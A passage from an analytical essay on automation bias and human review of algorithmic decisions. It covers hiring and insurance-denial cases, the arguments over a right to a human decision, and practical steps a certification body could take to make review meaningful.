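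*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

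About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

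Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, since people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

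The two experiments differ in how closely people followed the AI's advice, probably because the tasks were so different. The European applicants varied in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had many reasons to prefer someone the AI had not recommended. The American participants had little except the recommendation to separate the qualified candidates. But in both experiments the AI's bias carried over into the final decisions.

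### Does a person improve on the machine?

A reviewer can correct some errors and still make the decisions less accurate overall. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects four of the ten errors but overturns eight of the correct decisions, which leaves 86 correct.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better by itself, the people or the AI. The second difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two led to losses in decision-making tasks. It seemed to lead to gains in content-creation tasks, but these were not statistically significant.

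The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, working with the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. If the pattern still holds, human review will reduce average accuracy in more tasks, because the software will more often be better than the reviewer. But average accuracy counts all errors equally. If the reviewer's four corrections cleared innocent candidates and the eight new errors let cheats off, a certification body might reasonably think the review worthwhile.

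### Can reviewers do what policies expect of them?

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people behave. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide this oversight because they defer to wrong advice, override correct advice and bring in their own biases.

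Later experiments, including those on hiring, mostly support Green. But he surveyed policy texts and did not observe the officials working under them. Much of the research on how people make judgements with algorithms also used laypeople doing artificial tasks, with no more information than the software had, so officials who know the case may do better.

There is some evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused staff to see some wrong scores, and nobody had told them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff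 had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own view of the case.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found that recruiters improved on an AI's shortlists. It scored the gender fairness of the candidates whom recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, with higher scores meaning fairer results. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 once recruiters had chosen among them, though recruiters who searched without AI did slightly better, at 0.813. Results were fairest when recruiters looked through the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves. The recruiters could look beyond the AI's list, whereas the participants in the Washington experiment had to choose from five CVs.

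Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so they may be hard to keep in place in a busy office.

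Automation bias is also easier to measure when reviewers make a first judgement before seeing the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a measure that counts the cases in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure in 2024 and found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. The experts' overall performance still improved with the AI. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

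That 7% is far below the failure rate of the inexperienced radiologists, but the two figures measure different things. The pathologists had already chosen an answer, and their rate counts only the times they abandoned a correct one. The radiologists' rate includes images they would have misread without any advice.

Explanations help less reliably. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. At the certification body, an explanation would therefore help more when the software has detected a second person than when it has scored a candidate's gaze.

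Green's conclusion is therefore much stronger as a warning against assuming that people can oversee algorithms than as a claim that they cannot do so at all, which would be too broad. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Allegheny County could offer some evidence, but the certification body would have trouble finding any, since its approver has 40 seconds and sees only what the software drafted.

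### Reviewers at work: recruiters and insurance doctors

Most of the employers that spoke to the ICO about automated recruitment believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated ones. The employers took part voluntarily, and the findings, published in the ICO's March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, do not come from an audit or investigation.

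The difference lay mainly in how recruiters treated candidates with low scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Only the successful candidates get a human decision, because the software in effect rejects the others.

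In this kind of review, the manager may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable but will rarely discover that a red candidate was excellent, because the time saved comes largely from not reading red candidates' applications. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If a recruiter spent two minutes on each, it would take about 333 hours.

The regulator did not study outcomes, so the report doesn't show how many people employers wrongly rejected. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than average. In a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely, which suggests that the practice is common. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the regulator said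 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme example. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a Cigna system that checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of those for which the company considers a test or treatment appropriate. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for at least 264,000 of the denials.

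The average may even overstate how much individual attention each claim received. A former Cigna doctor said that they signed denials in batches and that 50 took about ten seconds. That is much less time than the certification body's 40 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The company says PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and does not stop anyone from getting care because the review happens afterwards. It also says most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

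A fast denial can be correct, for example when a plan clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, but it can also be wrong. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a bill for $350 after Cigna decided that his vitamin D test was not medically necessary, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that he had needed it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against PxDx denials, so most errors of this kind would probably stay hidden.

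Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 31 March, dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. Three plaintiffs lost their claims over PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that the system had not processed their denials. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. The judge held that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

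This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, so no court has yet found that the doctors failed to review the claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal law on employee benefits and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)), and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond.

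### What an override rate can show

Cigna's reviews were so fast that it is easy to suspect they were token. Most organisations have less striking evidence, and many would look first at how often reviewers override the tool. A rate close to zero could mean either that the tool is very good or that the reviewers are passive.

The override rate is e × h + (1 − e) × a, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong ones the reviewer overturns, and a is the share of right ones the reviewer overturns. An organisation that knows only the override rate cannot work out the other three numbers. At the certification body, the software flags 144 candidates, of whom 99 are honest and 45 cheated. Four approvers could handle these cases very differently:

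| Approver | Override rate | Honest candidates cleared, of 99 | Cheats cleared, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every draft | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Is careful but misses about half of the false flags | 35% | 50 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 drafts at random | 35% | about 34 | about 16 |
| Makes no mistakes | 69% | 99 | 0 |

The second and third approvers have the same override rate, but only the second reviews the drafts. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also overrode their AI often, but its bias still affected their decisions. The override rate can also fall without the approver becoming less careful. If the certification body bought much better software that wrongly flagged only ten honest candidates, even a perfect approver would override just 18% of the drafts.

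Reviewers can override the machine often and still miss many of its mistakes. After California's online bar exam, the State Bar dropped about 86% of the flags before sending any notices, but most of the remaining accusations still failed.

Managers can also keep the override rate low by pressing staff to follow the algorithm. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. Its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. A low override rate under such a target would be weak evidence that the predictions were right. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

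The success rate of appeals, by contrast, may overstate how often denials are wrong, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases may be more likely to do so. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 1,000 patients were denied care, about two would appeal, and both would probably win. That is worrying, but it doesn't mean that 900 of the denials were wrong.

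Frequent agreement with an AI doesn't necessarily show automation bias, because a reviewer who checks every case carefully will also agree often if the AI is usually right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, has this problem because it measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) suggest measuring a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from how readily they intervene. To do this, an organisation has to find out which recommendations were wrong without relying on the reviewer's decisions.

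Sometimes there is no agreed answer about whether the software made a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a software provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law relies more on context and judicial judgement. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation that meets the provider's measure may therefore still be wrong under the law. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to tell whether the software unduly influenced the reviewer. The certification body has the same difficulty with a candidate who looked away for ten seconds. If three experienced assessors would disagree about whether that was cheating, an approver's agreement with the software doesn't show whether the approver reviewed the case carefully.

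## Should human approval be compulsory?

If an organisation owes people a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, human review may be worthwhile even when reviewers miss many mistakes. *The right to human decision* reports that governments with power over most of the world's population have endorsed some right of this kind, and lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such a right has a sound basis.

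The rule in dispute would require prior human approval of every outcome. Most arguments about it concern judges and public agencies. They apply to a professional body mainly when it has comparable power, for instance because its members cannot work without its credential.

### Facts that nobody foresaw

Suppose a candidate keeps glancing at a smoke alarm that is beeping because its battery is low. The exam software has no way to record the alarm, so it scores these glances like any others. A person who hears the beeping understands immediately why the candidate is looking away.

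Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the idea behind such cases, which he calls individual justice. He argues that people deserve to have their cases judged on their own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and that only human judgement can provide this because software can only generalise. Better design does not solve the problem, as Binns (2019) had already explained in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, because even a model built to treat similar individuals alike still groups together everyone who shares the same recorded features.

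Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the most thorough reply. Lawmakers often deliberately choose closed rules. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour ignores the driver's reasons, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, so a reviewer who learns those reasons has nothing to add. If software overlooks something that matters, Huq would rather correct the model for everyone than correct decisions one at a time. That works for common omissions, such as eye conditions, but nobody can anticipate every rare circumstance, such as a beeping smoke alarm. A current AI model might detect the beeping without being programmed to, so the second premise is weaker in practice than it was in 2022.

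Binns also recognises that relying on people risks giving some cases more human judgement than others. At the certification body, a candidate who writes a good letter may get a second look when an equally innocent but less articulate candidate does not.

Huq accepts a narrower point about evidence that is important for accusations of cheating. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees the screen believes it is blue because of what it is showing. The absent owner, who relies on the 90% figure, would believe it was blue whatever it showed. Huq argues that penalties based on statistical evidence like the owner's do not deter, presumably because behaving well does not protect anyone from them.

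A gaze score is largely this kind of statistical evidence, while a clip of someone dictating answers is not. This difference supports a rule that no penalty may rest on a score alone, but it doesn't show that the clip's reviewer must be human.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) starts from the premises that public agencies owe people notice, a chance to be heard and clear reasons, and that automation undermines all three. She attributes this partly to programmers changing the rules when they turn them into code, since neither the public nor the courts can review those changes. She concludes that the old procedures are no longer enough.

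But Citron does not conclude that a person must approve every decision. She warns that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is infallible. Her remedy is closer to investigating the software, with quality control and ways to inspect the coded rules. Her argument supports compulsory approval only if one also assumes that a human approver can give the real reasons for a decision and a machine cannot.

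Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, disputes that extra premise. She imagines a judge torn equally between two legal theories that give obvious but opposite answers to a case. The judge can rationally toss a coin, but cannot say so in the judgment, because the case has an obvious answer under either theory. The published reasons will therefore differ from what settled the case, even though the judge is honest and careful. Cox argues that more sophisticated ways of handling this kind of doubt have the same result.

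Her argument about judges' inner reasoning is convincing, but a candidate only needs a reason they can check. If the panel writes "you read from a sheet at 14:32", the candidate can check the recording without knowing how the panel reasoned. But software can now write such sentences too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that generative AI may take over even the task of justifying decisions, because it imitates the wording of past rulings so well.

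The ability to give reasons is therefore no longer a good way to distinguish people from machines. People can still be held accountable in a way machines can't, because members can question the chair of a disciplinary panel at the annual meeting and vote the chair out. But a named officer could be held accountable for the whole system in the same way without approving each case.

### Judges who could be judged

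In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a case for human judges that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in turn, because this makes judgment a form of self-rule. On this view, an AI system should not judge people because it cannot stand trial itself. They would accept AI judges only once the legal system also has AI defendants.

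Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, added that people who could be in the defendant's place are better able to show mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. But Huq had already argued that because nobody has a right to mercy, the hope for it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision.

The stronger reply, from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, is that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might serve in other ways. For example, if the aim is to restrain harsh judges, an institution could cap the penalties its software may impose.

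Under this argument, the human approver must also be someone who could face the same charge. A panel of certified professionals meets this condition, but a staff member of the certification body may not, because they may hold no credential to lose.

### Being heard by a person

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if an AI system would reach the same decision as human experts. In her view, respect for a person's dignity requires someone to take up a life-changing decision as their own, aware of what it means for that person, and AI cannot do this. The case is strongest where the decision-maker already has duties to the person, as a doctor has to a patient.

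Susienka does not think a power to override the software is enough, because people seldom use it and it still distances them from those affected. She considers the 40-second approval close to worthless because the staff member passes on a result without adopting it as their own judgment. She also worries about the effect on decision-makers, since people who regularly have to apply a punishment keep asking whether it is right. A panel that had to penalise a third parent because a toddler walked into the room would probably change the rule.

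Huq replies that people should not assume a human decision-maker will treat them with more dignity. A hearing can mean having your failings aired in front of a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or takes a dislike to you. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The preference for human decision-makers may also be particular to our time. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) suggests that the public may one day call for AI decisions instead.

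Both are probably right about different people. One member accused of something shameful might prefer to be judged by a machine, while another might find that insulting. This is a reason to let the accused member choose, which compulsory human approval does not allow.

The quality of a hearing also matters, whoever conducts it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a legal decision-maker is expected to respond to the parties' arguments without letting them determine the decision. A language model that any well-written letter could persuade would fail this test, as would a panel that had made up its mind beforehand.

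### What a compulsory reviewer can make worse

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professionals who judge the same case often disagree, which is unfair because the outcome depends on who handles it. Fixed software gives the same file the same result, so adding human review brings back some of that unfairness.

Huq gives the example of US federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. By one estimate, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

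The best reply is that applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is sound. Robodebt treated everyone with the same annual income alike, and was consistently wrong. Organisations can also limit the variation by using people only for cases where the software's confidence is low. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this approach, in which the person can take further information into account, as an underdeveloped line of research.

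Huq himself proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He tests it on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq sympathises, but points out that people who were correctly refused will appeal too, and that money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than innocence is. He concludes that if machines make fewer mistakes overall and reviewers add new ones, people are better protected by a right to a system that performs to a proper standard and does not rely on flawed training data.

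This would do little for Taylor if the system worked well on average but was wrong about her. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who defend a right to contest AI decisions, object that Huq would replace challenges to individual decisions with challenges to the whole system. Few people who are refused housing could challenge a whole system.

Another objection, from Cox, is that a right to a "better" decision assumes we know what "better" means. The certification body has to choose how many honest candidates it will risk penalising to catch one more cheat. A panel that is unsure can reconsider that choice in each case, but setting a threshold of 80 fixes it in advance for everybody.

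Huq made an exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he thought machines could not handle in the foreseeable future. Deciding whether expulsion is a proportionate penalty would surely be one of these. But Cox doubts that the exception holds now that language models can imitate moral reasoning. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of such decisions today needs a reason like Susienka's, which does not depend on machines making them badly.

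Compulsory approval can also harm the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If an organisation gives a reviewer responsibility without real control, and the public blames the reviewer for failures, compulsory approval protects the organisation more than anyone else. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, quoted by Susienka, adds that people in this position may understandably be reluctant to intervene.

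This argument defeats token review, but a reviewer with enough time and authority has real control. Lawmakers could also shift liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, as *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) raises a subtler worry, that a reviewer with full power to override the system can still inherit its way of framing the question. For example, if the system's draft refers to "evasive eye movements", the reviewer may ask only whether they were evasive enough.

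In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, although the combination has problems of its own. One way the law encourages organisations to add a person, they write, is by shielding the resulting decisions from challenge. A required reviewer can therefore make a bad system look respectable and make it harder to challenge.

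They take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They want policymakers to specify why a person is involved, such as to correct errors, justify the outcome, protect dignity or slow the process down. The person who approves a decision in 40 seconds only slows the process slightly.

Finally, review takes time. An association that renews 20,000 memberships a year would need 1,000 staff hours to spend three minutes on each. Members who have done nothing wrong would wait longer, and some may be unable to work until their renewal arrives. The obvious solution is to review only the outcomes that hurt someone.

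### If the software is more accurate than the panel

Suppose software judges 97 of 100 accusations correctly and a human panel gets 90 right. Not all the arguments about compulsory human approval depend on which is more accurate.

| Argument | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A person can weigh unforeseen facts | Partly; the panel still helps where it knows something the software does not |
| Someone must answer for the outcome | Yes, but one officer could answer for the whole system |
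| Judges should be open to being judged | Yes |
| Being heard by a person has its own worth | Yes |
| People are inconsistent and biased | Yes, and it becomes stronger |
| A well-tested machine protects people better | Yes, if people agree on what counts as correct |
| The reviewer takes blame without control | Yes; overriding a better tool is riskier for the reviewer |
| A reviewer can legitimise a bad system | Partly; there is less to hide, but rare errors become harder to challenge |
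| Review costs time and delays good outcomes | Yes, and it becomes stronger |

Anyone who still wants the panel to decide alone must accept seven more wrong results in every 100 cases. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept extra errors of this kind, since they would keep some human judgment even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense.

An association can avoid much of this dilemma by having the software propose every expulsion and giving the panel only a veto. The panel then cannot add wrongful expulsions, and any errors it introduces let guilty members stay. This holds only if the association doesn't let the software propose expulsions more readily because it expects the panel to catch the errors.

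Huq would object that letting guilty people off also harms others. In bail cases, a reviewer who wrongly overturns a correct prediction may free someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. A veto is therefore easier to justify for an association of wedding planners than for one that certifies anaesthetists. The anaesthetists' association might also suspend the member while the panel considers the case.

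### Three decisions under five rules

Compulsory approval of everything is only one of the available rules.

| Rule | Renewing an undisputed membership | Refusing a credential | Expelling a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every outcome | Delays a result nobody disputes | Delays every pass as well | Protects the member before any harm |
| A person approves adverse outcomes only | Staff see only the renewals that fail | Good protection at moderate cost | Protects the member just as well |
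| Right to contest afterwards | Enough | Enough for simple refusals, too late if a job depends on the result | Too late by itself |
| Testing before use | Enough, with occasional checks | Necessary, but gives nobody a hearing | Necessary for any software that flags members |
| Ban on software deciding | Wasteful | Excessive where an answer key settles the result | Reasonable |

Hardly any of the arguments for human approval apply to the renewal. The member has paid and met the conditions, so nobody has to judge a person or deliver bad news. AUSPUBLAW accepts automation in sufficiently simple, low-stakes cases if people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. But if the software finds that a member has not completed the required training, it should pass the case to staff, because the renewal is then open to dispute.

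Whether the refusal of a credential needs human approval depends on the reason for it. If a candidate scores 58 in a multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 60, the rule leaves no room for judgement, and a reviewer could do little except check the arithmetic. If the answer sheet was misread, the candidate could have the error corrected through a right to contest the result. A refusal because of suspected cheating, or because the applicant is supposedly not "of good character", does depend on judgement, and the applicant may have an explanation that nobody anticipated. A person should make that decision before the refusal is sent.

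The arguments for human approval are strongest for expulsion, because all of them apply. The member already belongs to the association and may lose a livelihood, the panel consists of peers, and someone has to decide whether the penalty is proportionate. Cost is a weak objection, since few associations expel many members. A ban on letting software decide expulsions would change little for associations that already hold proper hearings, and would stop others from replacing hearings with software.

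The association should not make this protection optional in its terms and conditions. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes contracts that lead people to give up due process for automated judgment, and says that vulnerable people in particular should not be induced to sign away basic rights. That position is in tension with letting an accused member choose an automated decision. A sensible compromise is to offer the choice only after the accusation, when the member knows what is at stake, and never as a condition of joining.

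A ban can also go too far if it covers detection as well as decisions. Huq recalls that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to dig, and found far fewer defective pipes. An association that banned software from searching for groups of copied answers could similarly lose a useful check, even though a human panel would have judged every case the software found.

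## How can an organisation make the review real?

A real review depends as much on the conditions an organisation gives its reviewers as on the reviewers. The EDPS's 2025 paper adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, enough freedom to use the override in practice, and intentions that fit the role. The certification body's approver clearly has only the first.

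An organisation can meet all four in eight steps, from listing the tools to hearing appeals. Regulators recommend most of these steps, but researchers have tested only a few in experiments, so an organisation also has to test its own reviewers.

### List the tools, then sort the decisions

The list should include every tool that scores, flags, ranks or summarises people, whatever the organisation calls it. In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that people are still involved in many of them. That inference seems optimistic, given what the ICO found about employers' recruitment tools.

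The certification body's list would include its face-matching tool, the cheating score, the software that drafts penalties and the chatbot that an investigator uses to summarise candidates' letters. The chatbot is easy to miss because nobody bought it to make decisions. Each tool should have a named owner, as the ICO suggests for AI agents, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). This step has failed if an appeal file mentions a tool that isn't on the list.

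The organisation then sorts its decisions by how badly each could affect someone, how soon, and whether a correction would undo the harm. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee high-impact decisions, and gives disciplinary proceedings as an example. At the certification body, revoking a credential would need two reviewers, while asking for a clearer identity photo would need none. The sorting was wrong if people report losing work over a decision the body had classed as minor.

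The body could check a sample of the 4,856 candidates whom the software clears. The checklist gives 10% as a possible rate, or about 486 recordings. Only five of the cleared candidates cheated, so a random sample of that size has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. A sample is more useful for finding out whether the software has a fault or treats some groups differently.

### Hold the outcome until a qualified person has decided

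The review has to come before the outcome takes effect. In October 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised on software that selects people for checks by the tax, benefits and customs services. It considered such selection lawful without a specific statute if officials use it only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information, and meaningful human review comes before any consequences (Tweede Kamer (2025)). Further conditions include assessing the risk of discrimination beforehand (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024)).

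On that model, a score of 83 could prompt a letter asking the candidate for an explanation, but it could not suspend the credential. The body should set up its system to block any penalty without a recorded decision. It can check this by comparing the time of each decision with the time the penalty took effect. The review also needs a deadline, because someone could lose a job if their result is withheld during the review.

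Reviewers need more than the formal authority to change a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it but rarely did. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a trainer warned staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves.

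The EDPS checklist recommends stating the power to override in the reviewer's job description, though this would have done little to help the Polish advisers. It also recommends letting reviewers pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. For example, a reviewer who saw three wrong face matches in one morning could stop the tool for everyone. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, adds that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers.

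Reviewers also have to know both the exam rules and how the software goes wrong. The EDPS paper cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training showed less automation bias later. The Dutch authority suggests asking reviewers how the output would change if an input changed, and how often the algorithm makes mistakes. Reviewers at the certification body should know before they start that about seven in ten flags are wrong. If nobody understands both the subject and the software, a small team can share the work.

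### Show the evidence before the score

People tend to judge later information against whatever they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster", or even a risk score shown in red, can influence the reviewer. The certification body's approver sees the drafted penalty first, so it is likely to anchor their judgement of the case.

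Instead, the reviewer could open the recording at the flagged times and read the candidate's explanation, without seeing the score or the draft. After entering a provisional finding, they would see the score and the signals behind it, and could change the finding if they wrote down why. The experiments in which people decided before seeing a machine's advice support this order. The EDPS notes that some radiologists who work with AI already follow this order, and advises auditors to check whether it works better for a particular task.

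The reviewer still knows from the flagged times that the software flagged the recording. To stop reviewers from trusting every selection, the Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The body could mix in 30 recordings of unflagged candidates, with moments marked at random, so that reviewers could no longer assume every file contained something suspicious.

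A reviewer also needs information that the software lacks. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers without such information tend to rely on the output (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019)). An explanation of the output is a poor substitute. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A doctor's note about an eye condition would therefore help the certification body's reviewer more than a chart of the signals that raised the score.

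This step is failing if reviewers who initially disagree with the software's output nearly always end up accepting it, or if their written findings repeat the wording of the draft.

### Give reviewers time to read

The approver spends 40 seconds on each of the body's 144 flags (45 cheats and 99 honest candidates) and finishes in 96 minutes. Spending 45 minutes on each would take 108 hours. A reviewer might spend 20 of the 45 minutes on the flagged parts of the recording, 10 on the candidate's account and any documents, 5 on the software's output and 10 on writing reasons.

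| Arrangement | Reviews | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, 40 seconds each | 144 | 1.6 hours |
| One reviewer, 45 minutes each | 144 | 108 hours |
| A second reviewer for each penalty that the first supports | 238 | 178.5 hours |
| Two reviewers for every flag | 288 | 216 hours |
| One reviewer, after the supplier cuts wrongful flags from 2% to 0.2% of honest candidates | 55 | 41 hours |

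The third row assumes that the first reviewer clears 50 of the 99 honest candidates, which leaves 94 cases for the second.

The 108 hours come to 78 seconds for each of the 5,000 people who sat the exam. The body could add the cost of this time to the exam fee without many candidates noticing. Better software would save more time than faster reviewers and lead to fewer false accusations.

The EDPS checklist recommends limiting the number of cases per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during a review. With a limit of six cases a day each, three reviewers would review the 144 flags in eight working days. The Dutch authority does not set an ideal review time, since the time needed depends on the decision. The 45 minutes per case is an assumption, so the body should time a few reviewers on practice cases before it sets the limit. If reviewers spend less time on each case as the queue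 grows, the workload is too high.

Performance targets can undermine human review. The EDPS attributes the lack of proper review in the Robodebt scheme partly to targets that rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. The certification body should therefore not reward reviewers for closing cases quickly.

### Record reasons, and send appeals to someone else

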